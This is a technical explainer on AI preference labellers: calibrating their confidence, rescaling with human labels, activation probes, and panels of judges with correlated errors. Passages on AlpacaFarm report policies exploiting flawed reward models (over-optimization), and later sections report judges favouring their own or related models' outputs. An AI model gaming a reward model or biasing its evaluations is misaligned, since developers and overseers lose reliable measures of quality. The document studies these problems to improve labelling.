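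Suppose a user asks which planet is the hottest, and one reply correctly says Venus while the other says Mercury, which is closer to the Sun. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the Venus reply, a labeller that gives it 0.99 is right about the fact but overestimates the annotators' support by 29 points. Suppose another user asks whether astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and 70 of 100 annotators prefer the reply that says yes. A labeller that gives this reply 0.7 matches the annotators' split exactly but is wrong about the fact, because the wall is too narrow to see from there.

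Some pairs involve no such fact. If 70 of 100 people prefer a warm birthday message to a funny one, a labeller with complete knowledge of both messages should still answer 0.7. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from ambiguity in the question, and nothing can remove it. The other comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training or a search for information can reduce it. Careful reasoning should therefore move a label about a fact towards 0 or 1 but leave a label about taste near the true split. In practice, a written rationale tends to push both kinds of label towards 0 or 1.

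*Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the second meaning. It defines the correct label for a pair as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the second response, and trains judges to predict that probability. A judge that only names a winner typically gives the majority's choice, without showing what share of annotators would disagree.

Separating the two meanings of stated confidence requires several human labels per pair, but most preference datasets have only one. Suppose a labeller gives 0.7 on 100 pairs and the human label matches its choice on 70 of them. Annotators might be unanimous on every pair, in which case the labeller picked the wrong response on 30 and a better labeller could improve the labels. Or annotators might split 70 to 30 on every pair, in which case the labels are already as good as they can be.

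### Measuring calibration

A labeller is calibrated if the choices it makes with 0.8 confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence value. To check this, a developer sorts the labels into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of choices that match the human label. Here is an invented example with 200 pairs.

| Average confidence | Pairs | Matches | Observed share | Gap |
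|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 29 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

error = 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.105

This labeller is overconfident, mostly when its stated confidence is highest. Training on the pairs labelled 0.95 would push the reward model towards a score gap of 2.94, but their observed share of 0.80 justifies a gap of only 1.39.

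The error depends on the choice of bins, and small bins give noisy estimates. In a bin of 50 pairs, an observed share of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the gap of 0.10 in the middle row could be due to chance.

Labels can also have a low calibration error without being informative. The labeller in the table matches people on 72% of pairs. If it gave every winner 0.72, its calibration error would be zero, but its labels would not show which pairs were close. Another labeller might give 0.90 on half of the pairs and 0.54 on the other half, and be right on 90% and 54% of them respectively. It would have the same accuracy and calibration error, but its labels would separate the clear pairs from the doubtful ones.

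The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and the first of these labellers scores 0.20 and the second 0.17.

### What preference training does to the probabilities

In 2022, Bai and colleagues reported fairly well calibrated probabilities from a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters. Most developers now use models that have also gone through instruction tuning and preference training.

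This later training tends to damage calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base models each made only 38 to 104 confident mistakes on the whole set. They mostly gave their wrong answers a low probability, whereas the post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of 0.95 or more.

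The type of training seems to matter as well as the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the correct answers, produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The difference may come from the loss functions. If 70% of the training examples for a question give answer A, the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. The hard-label DPO loss on a single pair instead keeps falling as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly.

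Further training can partly restore a model's calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DPO had made overconfident, and improved its calibration without reducing its language abilities. This method requires access to the model's weights.

These studies mostly measured confidence in answers to questions, not in preference verdicts, so the size of the effect on labelling is uncertain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration figures for developers to consult in reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

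### Asking the labeller for a number

A developer can also ask the labeller to write out a probability, which researchers call verbalized confidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared this with token probabilities on 490 pairs of chatbot responses. In one condition, the labeller's token probabilities for "A" and "B" served as its confidence. In the other, the prompt asked for the probability that A was better and allowed only a number in reply. The table shows how often A won in each confidence bin, according to the dataset's reference scores.

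| Bin | Written probability: stated | A won | Token probability: stated | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages count all five bins equally, regardless of how many pairs each holds. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably increase their average gap.

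The written probabilities are unreliable in the middle of the scale. When the judge gave A a 0.69 chance of winning, A won less often than when the judge gave it a 0.43 chance. Some of that may be noise, since there were only 490 pairs in total, but a developer who used these numbers as soft labels could trust little more than the two ends.

Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability forces the model to deliberate about its uncertainty. The prompt left no room for written deliberation, so this is a guess about what happens inside the model. Equally, models may have learned from text to write moderate numbers such as 0.7 or 0.85, which happen to be closer to the truth than 0.98.

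### A warning against overconfidence

In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tried to improve the written confidence of up to 18 models by changing the prompt. The judge reads one text, answers True or False to a question such as whether a summary captures the important content of an article, and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. A rubric defines the scale; for example, 70 to 84 means good evidence with minor ambiguities.

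Hsiao added a warning and a self-debate to this prompt. The warning begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and tells the judge to look for reasons it might be wrong. In the self-debate, the judge argues for True, then for False, and then decides, all within one answer.

The next table gives results for six of ten leading models on AggreFact, where the judge checks claims against source documents. Each cell shows the result with the plain prompt, then with both additions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on true claims and on false ones.

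| Model | Calibration error | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 4.1% | 81.3% → 80.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% → 4.4% | 81.7% → 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% → 13.5% | 80.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% → 9.1% | 81.3% → 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% → 3.3% | 80.9% → 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% → 11.2% | 83.3% → 83.0% |

Calibration improved for all ten models. The five older ones paid for it with an average loss of 1.8 points of balanced accuracy, while the five newer ones gained 0.7. (Hsiao calls the groups pre-2025 and post-2025, although GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025, are in the older group.)

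Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. Self-debate alone barely changed the calibration error, and adding it to the warning raised the error by about 2 points each for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A developer using those models for soft labels might do better with the warning alone. However, self-debate raised GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy by 1.3 points, so it may still be worth using with that model when picking the correct winner matters more than calibrated probabilities.

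The warning probably worked because all ten models were overconfident. Its wording is the same for every model, so it could make an already cautious labeller too cautious. The warning also describes the judge as especially overconfident when it answers False, an answer that has no equivalent when a labeller chooses between two responses. The wording would need to be changed and tested again for preference labels.

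Hsiao also tested how much a judge's correlation with expert ratings depends on how well the experts agree with one another. The test compared written confidence with scores computed from log-probabilities, using summaries that experts had rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. The experts agreed most about consistency and least about relevance. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the log-probability scores depended less on expert agreement for their correlation with the ratings. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, written confidence depended less on it. The correlation between written confidence and the ratings also rose steadily from one GPT generation to the next.

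The paper's advice to prefer written confidence goes further than this result supports. The result covers four models from one company, and each model's trend is based on only three criteria. The study measured agreement with expert ratings, not calibration error, and its judges scored one text at a time. Landesberg did compare the two signals on pairs of texts. Given both studies, written confidence is a reasonable first choice for recent closed models, but neither study shows that it would produce better preference labels.

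### Which models return log-probabilities

Many models do not return log-probabilities, so developers cannot use them in place of stated confidence. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not. The paper's main text dates the change to 3.1 Pro, while a table in its supplement lists 3.0 Pro, from November 2025, as already not returning them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 did not return them either. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do so only in some configurations, and for the five most likely tokens instead of 20.

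Five tokens can be too few to cover a scale from 1 to 10. Even the five-point scale in Hsiao's comparison fits only if all five tokens are scores, so the five-token limit may have put log-probability scoring at a slight disadvantage on the newer GPT models.

The same table casts some doubt on the comparison with 490 pairs. Landesberg's main judge was GPT-5, but the appendix with the confidence results does not name the model that supplied the log-probabilities. If GPT-5 wrote the probabilities and another model supplied the log-probabilities, some of the difference between 0.12 and 0.27 is due to the change of model.

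### Rescaling with a small set of human labels

Whatever the source of the probabilities, a developer can correct them against human labels. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. It converts each probability to log-odds, divides by T and converts back:

corrected p = sigmoid(ln(p / (1 − p)) / T)

The developer collects human labels for a sample of pairs, chooses the T that makes those labels most probable, and applies it to the whole dataset. A T above 1 moves every label towards 0.5.

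In the invented example, the labels of 0.95 were right 80% of the time. A temperature T of about 2.1 turns 0.95 into 0.80. It also turns 0.80 into 0.66, where the observed share of correct labels was 0.70, and 0.60 into 0.55, where it was 0.58. A single temperature can't correct every bin exactly, but the calibration error falls from 0.105 to about 0.02. Temperature scaling also keeps the confident pairs in order, whereas clamping would give them all the same label.

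Landesberg proves that a correction that preserves the order of scores cannot change which response ranks first, except by breaking ties. Temperature scaling is such a correction, so it has no effect on labeller agreement and cannot fix a labeller that picks the wrong responses.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. For preference pairs, the added number should be zero, because otherwise the corrected probabilities of the two responses would not add up to 1.

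*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a different correction for a judge's single scores, matching them to human ratings by rank. If 90% of the judge's scores are 8 or lower, and 90% of the human ratings are 6 or lower, an 8 from the judge becomes a 6. The method suits a judge that uses only the upper half of the scale.

The human labels have to come from the same kind of pairs as the dataset. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 maths answers for a 27-billion-parameter model and applied it to four other kinds of task. Calibration error rose on all four, most on instruction following, where it went from 0.199 to 0.300. Correcting a labeller on maths and then using it on everyday chat could therefore make its labels worse.

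### Repeated sampling

A developer with only a text interface can ask for a verdict many times, with random sampling, and use the share of verdicts for each response as the label. This needs no human labels but takes many calls. If the labeller would choose A 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 28 points with 10 verdicts and 9 points with 100.

The share also has a different meaning from either kind of 0.7. It measures how often the labeller's verdicts disagree with each other, so a labeller that made the same mistake every time would give the wrong reply a label of 1. There is also no reason to expect a model's verdicts to vary in the same proportions as people's. A developer therefore still needs human labels to find out how a share of 0.7 corresponds to human judgements.

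### Reading the labeller's activations

Before a language model assigns probabilities to "1" and "2", it computes lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the human label from these numbers. The developer runs the labeller on each pair in both orders, saves the activations at the point where the verdict would come, and fits the probe on pairs with human labels, without changing the labeller. The probe's probabilities then serve as the labels for the other pairs.

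*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested this on 50 open models. On the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the models' verdicts matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. Probes on the same models matched it 84.6% of the time.

Much of that gain could come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain some information about quality that the verdicts do not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that this does not show that the model used that information to reach its verdict.

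The gain depends heavily on the type of data. The second column below gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two responses.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

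Probes help most where length predicts the human label. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using one when length alone predicts at least about 75% of the labels, which a developer can check before fitting a probe. On Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, which contain ordinary human choices between chatbot replies, the probe added 1.5 points on one and lost 2.7 on the other. These two datasets are closest to the pairs that AI labellers usually judge, so for everyday preference data, averaging over both orders works nearly as well as a probe. Probes also gave no advantage on two benchmarks where the judge scored single answers against a rubric.

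The study compared a smaller probe, with 41 parameters, against simpler corrections across six judges and four benchmarks, giving each method the same 256 human labels. The probe averaged 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for a prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position, and 60.0% for averaging over both orders. Taking a majority of five sampled verdicts also scored below the probe. The probe's advantage again came almost entirely from LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

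Probe labels also worked better for preference training. Mukherjee and Sitaram took labels for the same pairs from the judge's verdicts, the small probe and humans, and trained small policies on each set with DPO. They then measured the policies' accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs.

| Pairs and policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
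| LLMBar, 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B, other judge | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

In the first row, probe labels recovered about 90% of the difference between verdict labels and human labels, although that test had only 80 pairs. The held-out pairs come from the same benchmark, where shorter answers usually win, so a policy that had only learned to prefer short answers would also score well. A test on ordinary chat data would be more informative, and the HH-RLHF result suggests that the gain there would be small.

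A probe's confidence can also help decide which pairs to send to people for review. On LLMBar, the judges' own confidence was worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so reviewing their least confident verdicts would have missed many errors. The probe's confidence was much better at separating the two.

### Judges trained to give probabilities

With enough data, a developer can train the judge itself to output usable probabilities. The company FuturixAI built what it calls a decision model from Qwen3.8-27B. Its trained output layer gives a probability for each named option, and the model writes no text. Agnihotri and Kapoor of FuturixAI used it to train a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on maths problems.

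For each solution, they asked the judge whether the final answer was correct, once in each option order, and averaged the two probabilities. They then applied Platt scaling, fitted on the 1,024 maths answers and kept fixed during training, and used the result as the policy's reward. For comparison, they repeated the run with the original Qwen3.8-27B, using the same prompt and corrections but reading the probabilities of its answer tokens.

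A policy's responses change as it trains, which could worsen a judge's calibration. Over 25,600 solutions from the training run, the decision model had a calibration error of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the ordinary model. The decision model's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. On held-out problems, the policy improved from 72.2% to 76.8% with the decision model and to 75.5% with the ordinary one, but each was run only once, so the 1.3-point gap between them could be chance.

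The calibration did not hold on harder problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave the policy's solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but 17% were correct. The decision model was also overconfident about code, where refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose the same remedy for hard maths but have not tried it.

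This judge gives probabilities of the first kind, since a maths answer is either correct or not. A conventional reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs gave better probabilities on two preference benchmarks when calibrated with the same number of labels. Its Brier score was 0.079 on RM-Bench, compared with 0.160 for the decision model, and 0.153 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.214. *Judging with Confidence* uses the share of annotators who prefer each response as its training target, which is a better match for labels that should predict people's choices.

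### Matching the route to the access

| What the developer can get from the labeller | Suitable routes | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A written probability with a warning against overconfidence, or repeated sampling | Weak calibration in the middle of the scale; many calls for sampling |
| Log-probabilities | Answer-token probabilities with temperature scaling | Overconfidence after preference training |
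| Activations and weights | A probe, or further training for calibration | Human labels from the same kind of pairs; hardware to run the model |

Temperature scaling can be used in every row, because it needs only a probability for each pair and some human labels. It is most useful when the labeller ranks the pairs correctly by confidence but gives probabilities that are too extreme. Where the ranking is wrong, as in the middle bins of Landesberg's test, the developer needs a better source of probabilities.

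About a hundred human-labelled pairs can be enough to fit a correction with one or two parameters, but checking it takes more. With 300 pairs that were not used for fitting, all labelled 0.8, the share where humans agreed with the labeller would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If the labels are meant to show how people's preferences divide, some of the budget should go to asking several annotators about the same pair. Ten annotators on each of 30 pairs would give only a rough split per pair, but could show whether the labeller's 0.7 labels reflect divided opinion or labelling errors.

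## Varying models, prompts and examples to diversify labels

A single labeller using a single prompt tends to repeat its mistakes, and a reward model learns repeated mistakes more readily than scattered ones. Developers have therefore tried using several models, prompts or sets of examples. Whether this helps depends on the kind of variety it adds.

### Noise, annotators and criteria

The simplest kind of label error is random noise. Suppose a program flips each label with a probability of 0.25. A response that would have won every comparison now wins 75% of them, so the target gap between the reward model's scores is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. A response that would have won 60% now wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%. Every probability moves halfway towards 0.5, and the better response stays ahead. The reward model would therefore learn the same ranking from unlimited data, but with smaller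 gaps between scores. It learns a worse ranking when data is limited, because a slight preference takes about four times as many labels to detect once it is halved.

Each annotator errs in a consistent direction, so using several reduces bias only if their biases differ. Suppose one annotator favours longer responses, another favours shorter ones and a third ignores length. If each pair of responses goes to one of them at random, the effects of length roughly cancel over the dataset. If all three favour longer responses, the labels will still be biased towards length.

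Two labels can conflict without either being wrong if they are based on different criteria. If a developer uses some prompts to ask which reply is kinder and others to ask which is safer, the reward model has to fit both sets of labels with one score per reply. The developer sets the balance by choosing how often to ask each question. The two replies' scores stay far apart when the criteria agree and end up close together when they conflict, whereas randomly flipping labels narrows the gap in both cases.

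### Thirteen simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined noise with differences between annotators. The aim was to let researchers test training methods cheaply before paying for human labels, so its labels had to resemble human ones, including their inconsistency.

The policy was LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 10,000 example responses. It wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators labelled the pairs. Five annotators used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Annotators that shared a model differed in their exemplars, how many pairs they judged at once and whether they answered in plain text or a structured format. One GPT-4 annotator had instructions to prefer long responses, and another had instructions to prefer short ones. All 13 sampled their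 answers at a temperature of 1.

People also contradict their own earlier labels, so the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random. They did this by choosing half of the labels by coin toss, which flipped a quarter of all the labels and halved the number of calls to the labellers.

Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a fourth person. Some single prompts did better, and one GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. Variety therefore did not raise agreement above that of the best single labeller. With the flips, the pool's agreement should fall to about 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 58%.

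The pool also showed some of the same preferences as people. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and the pool did so 64% of the time. People preferred responses containing lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the pool. One annotator that favours short responses was evidently not enough to cancel the others' preference for length.

Most of the variety came from the choice of model. Dubois and colleagues compared the annotators and found three clusters, one for each underlying model. Changing the examples or the format made less difference, so a developer who wants labellers that disagree should change the model first.

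### One consistent labeller against a noisy pool

The researchers then trained policies on labels from people, from the pool with flips and from a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. They looked for over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses starts to fall. Besides reinforcement learning, they tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger n makes it more likely that the chosen response scored highest because of a mistake by the reward model.

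The second column below gives each source's variability, or how often one of its labels differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The last column gives the share of comparisons with Davinci003 that the trained policy won, as judged by people. The policy won 44% before this training.

| Source of labels | Variability | Over-optimization | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
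| Pool with flips | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | No | Not tested |
| One GPT-4 prompt with flips | Not reported | Yes | Not tested |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

The random flips account for most of the over-optimization. Over-optimization appeared when Dubois and colleagues added flips to the labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and disappeared when they removed the flips from the pool, although it was strongest with both the pool and the flips. They suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can then exploit.

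This shows that noise can cause over-optimization, but it is weaker evidence that noise explains the over-optimization seen with human labels. The researchers chose a flip rate of 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced the effect, and it made the pool more variable than people are. Preferences that people share, such as a preference for lists, could also cause human labels to mislead a reward model.

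The absence of over-optimization with one GPT-4 prompt is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same prompt judged the results. If the policy had learned to exploit GPT-4's biases, the win rate would not have fallen. The human win rates are better evidence. People preferred the policy trained on the single labeller's output by a clear margin over the one trained on the noisy pool, which was no better than the starting policy.

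Dubois and colleagues conclude that a realistic simulator is not the same as a good source of training labels, and they recommend a single consistent annotator for training a policy directly. The experiment supports leaving out the random flips, but it doesn't show that a varied pool is harmful, because people never judged a policy trained on the pool without flips. Such a policy might still have done worse than the GPT-4 one, since eight of the 13 annotators used weaker models.

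### Drawing a principle at random

In 2022, Bai and colleagues varied the criteria by drawing one of 16 principles for each label. They report that this made the reward model's scores notably more robust than using one principle throughout, but give no figures.

A plausible reason is that each principle has quirks of wording. A principle based on what a wise and friendly person would say may favour chatty replies, while one based only on which reply is less harmful may favour refusals. If only one principle is used, its quirk affects every label. With 16, a quirk found in only one principle affects about 6% of the labels, while a concern shared by most of the principles affects nearly all of the labels.

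Asking all 16 questions about every pair would give a less noisy label but take 16 times as many queries. Asking one randomly drawn question per pair averages out to the same label over many similar pairs. With a fixed number of queries, it is usually better to label 16 different pairs once each than one pair 16 times, because the reward model also has to learn about different kinds of prompts.

Drawing principles at random is a poor fit when one criterion should always take priority. If two of the 16 principles concern dangerous instructions and the others concern tone, most labels will be based on tone. A developer who wants safety to override tone has to write that into every principle or use a separate rule.

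### Choosing the labeller

The choice of model can matter much more than the choice of prompt. Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 on summaries:

| Labeller | Labeller agreement |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% |

The range across models is 15 points, whereas the best prompt improved on the plainest one by about 2 points. The smaller models' stronger position bias probably explains part of the range across models.

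If a developer added variety by sending each pair to one of the three PaLM 2 models at random, the expected agreement would be the average of the three rates, 71.5%, which is 6.5 points lower than with the large model alone. Mixing labellers this way makes sense only if the large model has a systematic bias that the smaller models lack, and that bias does more damage than their extra errors.

The larger labeller need not be prohibitively expensive, because it labels the dataset once and is not used in the reinforcement learning that follows. However, it may improve the final policy only modestly. People preferred the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels to the starting policy on 71% of summaries, compared with 68% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

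### Why a panel counts for less than its size

A developer can give each pair to several labellers instead of one and combine their labels. If the labellers' errors are independent, the combined labels can be much more accurate than those of any single labeller. But language models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so they often fail on the same pairs.

To see how much this matters, write 1 for each pair a labeller gets wrong and 0 for each pair it gets right. Let v be the variance of these numbers, and r the correlation between any two labellers. The average over n labellers then has a variance of

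v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, the average over m labellers would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of labellers:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five labellers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones (5 / 3.4). Adding more helps little, because the equivalent number of independent labellers, m, can never exceed 1 / r, which is about 1.7 here.

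In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on four tasks. Three tasks concern everyday inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and have labels from 100 people for each item. The fourth uses response pairs from RewardBench.

| Task | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
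|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (response pairs) | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When the judges agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the reference answer is only what most people chose. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people has between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

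The best single judge beat the panel's majority vote on three of the four tasks, but a developer can't tell which judge is best without human labels. The best judge also varies by task, and was Qwen3-32B, an open model of moderate size, on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Using a panel therefore gives some protection against picking a poor labeller.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had reported a more favourable result in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, their panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge and cost less than a seventh as much. Both findings can be true, because a panel may beat the large judge a developer would otherwise have used and still lose to its own best member.

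Picking models from different companies does not remove the correlation between them. In Kohli's MNLI test, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also found more correlation between accurate models, so the most accurate models may be the least useful to combine.

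That study measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which Kohli reports as 60% on some benchmarks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found 87% on multiple-choice legal questions. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of these questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Preference pairs have only one wrong answer, so two labellers that are both wrong always agree, and a developer needs to use the correlation r instead of this measure.

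Kohli also found that rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answer options or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the number of effective votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking for written reasoning reduced the number to 1.94, perhaps because the models reason in similar ways. None of these changes made the models independent, but all nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so the experiment did not test whether giving each judge a different prompt would.

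Choosing panel members for their differences seems more promising. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges. Replacing at most two members improved both accuracy and diversity in all eight cases tested. The removed judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy but had largely duplicated the others' errors. Their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and finding the right replacements requires reference labels.

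### Labellers that favour their own outputs

Some labellers favour responses that they or related models wrote. Dubois and colleagues noticed this bias in their simulated annotators in 2023, but it is hard to measure because a strong model's own response may be the better one.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure how much models favour their own answers when quality is equal. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often the model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons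 between other models' answers.

| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. A developer therefore can't assume that a labeller favours its own answers, or correct for bias in the same direction for every model.

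The baseline seems to remove less of a judge's general preference for a style than the researchers argue. It takes answers from two other models, chooses one arbitrarily, and counts how often the judge picks that answer in both orders. This mostly measures how consistent the judge is, regardless of which style it prefers. A model that writes lists and prefers lists would still get a positive score, even if it could not recognise its own text. For training, it matters little whether the judge recognises its own text or just prefers lists, because the labels reward lists in either case.

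Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average among the models where it was large, so a bias of 30 points would typically fall to about 21.

In the usual pipeline both responses come from the policy, so the labeller has no response of its own to favour. It may still prefer the response closer to its own style, and the policy will then drift towards that style. The labeller can favour its own responses directly when a dataset mixes responses from several models and the labeller is one of them. In the soft-label experiments, for example, PaLM 2 L labelled pairs that included its own responses. The simplest precaution is to use a labeller that wrote none of the responses.

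A labeller may also be biased when it evaluates a policy trained on its own verdicts, because the policy has learned to produce responses that the labeller prefers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured student models trained on data from the judge or a related model. The bias was stronger for smaller students and hardest to detect on subjective questions.

In *AlpacaFarm*, the simulated annotators gave the policy trained on their noisy labels a win rate of 46.8%, ten points above the 36.7% they gave the starting policy. Human evaluators gave the trained policy 43%, one point below their score for the starting policy. A developer who used the same simulated annotators for labelling and evaluation would have reported a large improvement that people did not see. Final comparisons therefore need human evaluators, or at least a judge from a different model family.

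### Combining several verdicts

Suppose three labellers judge a pair. One is right on 90% of pairs and chooses A, while the other two are right on 60% and choose B. There are three common ways to combine their verdicts:

- A majority vote gives B as a hard label.
- Averaging gives A a soft label of 0.33, the share of votes for A. If the labellers return probabilities, developers average those instead.
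- Calibrated weighting gives each vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the labeller's accuracy on pairs with human labels. The accurate labeller gets 2.20 and the other two get 0.41 each. The total for A is 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, and sigmoid(1.39) = 0.80.

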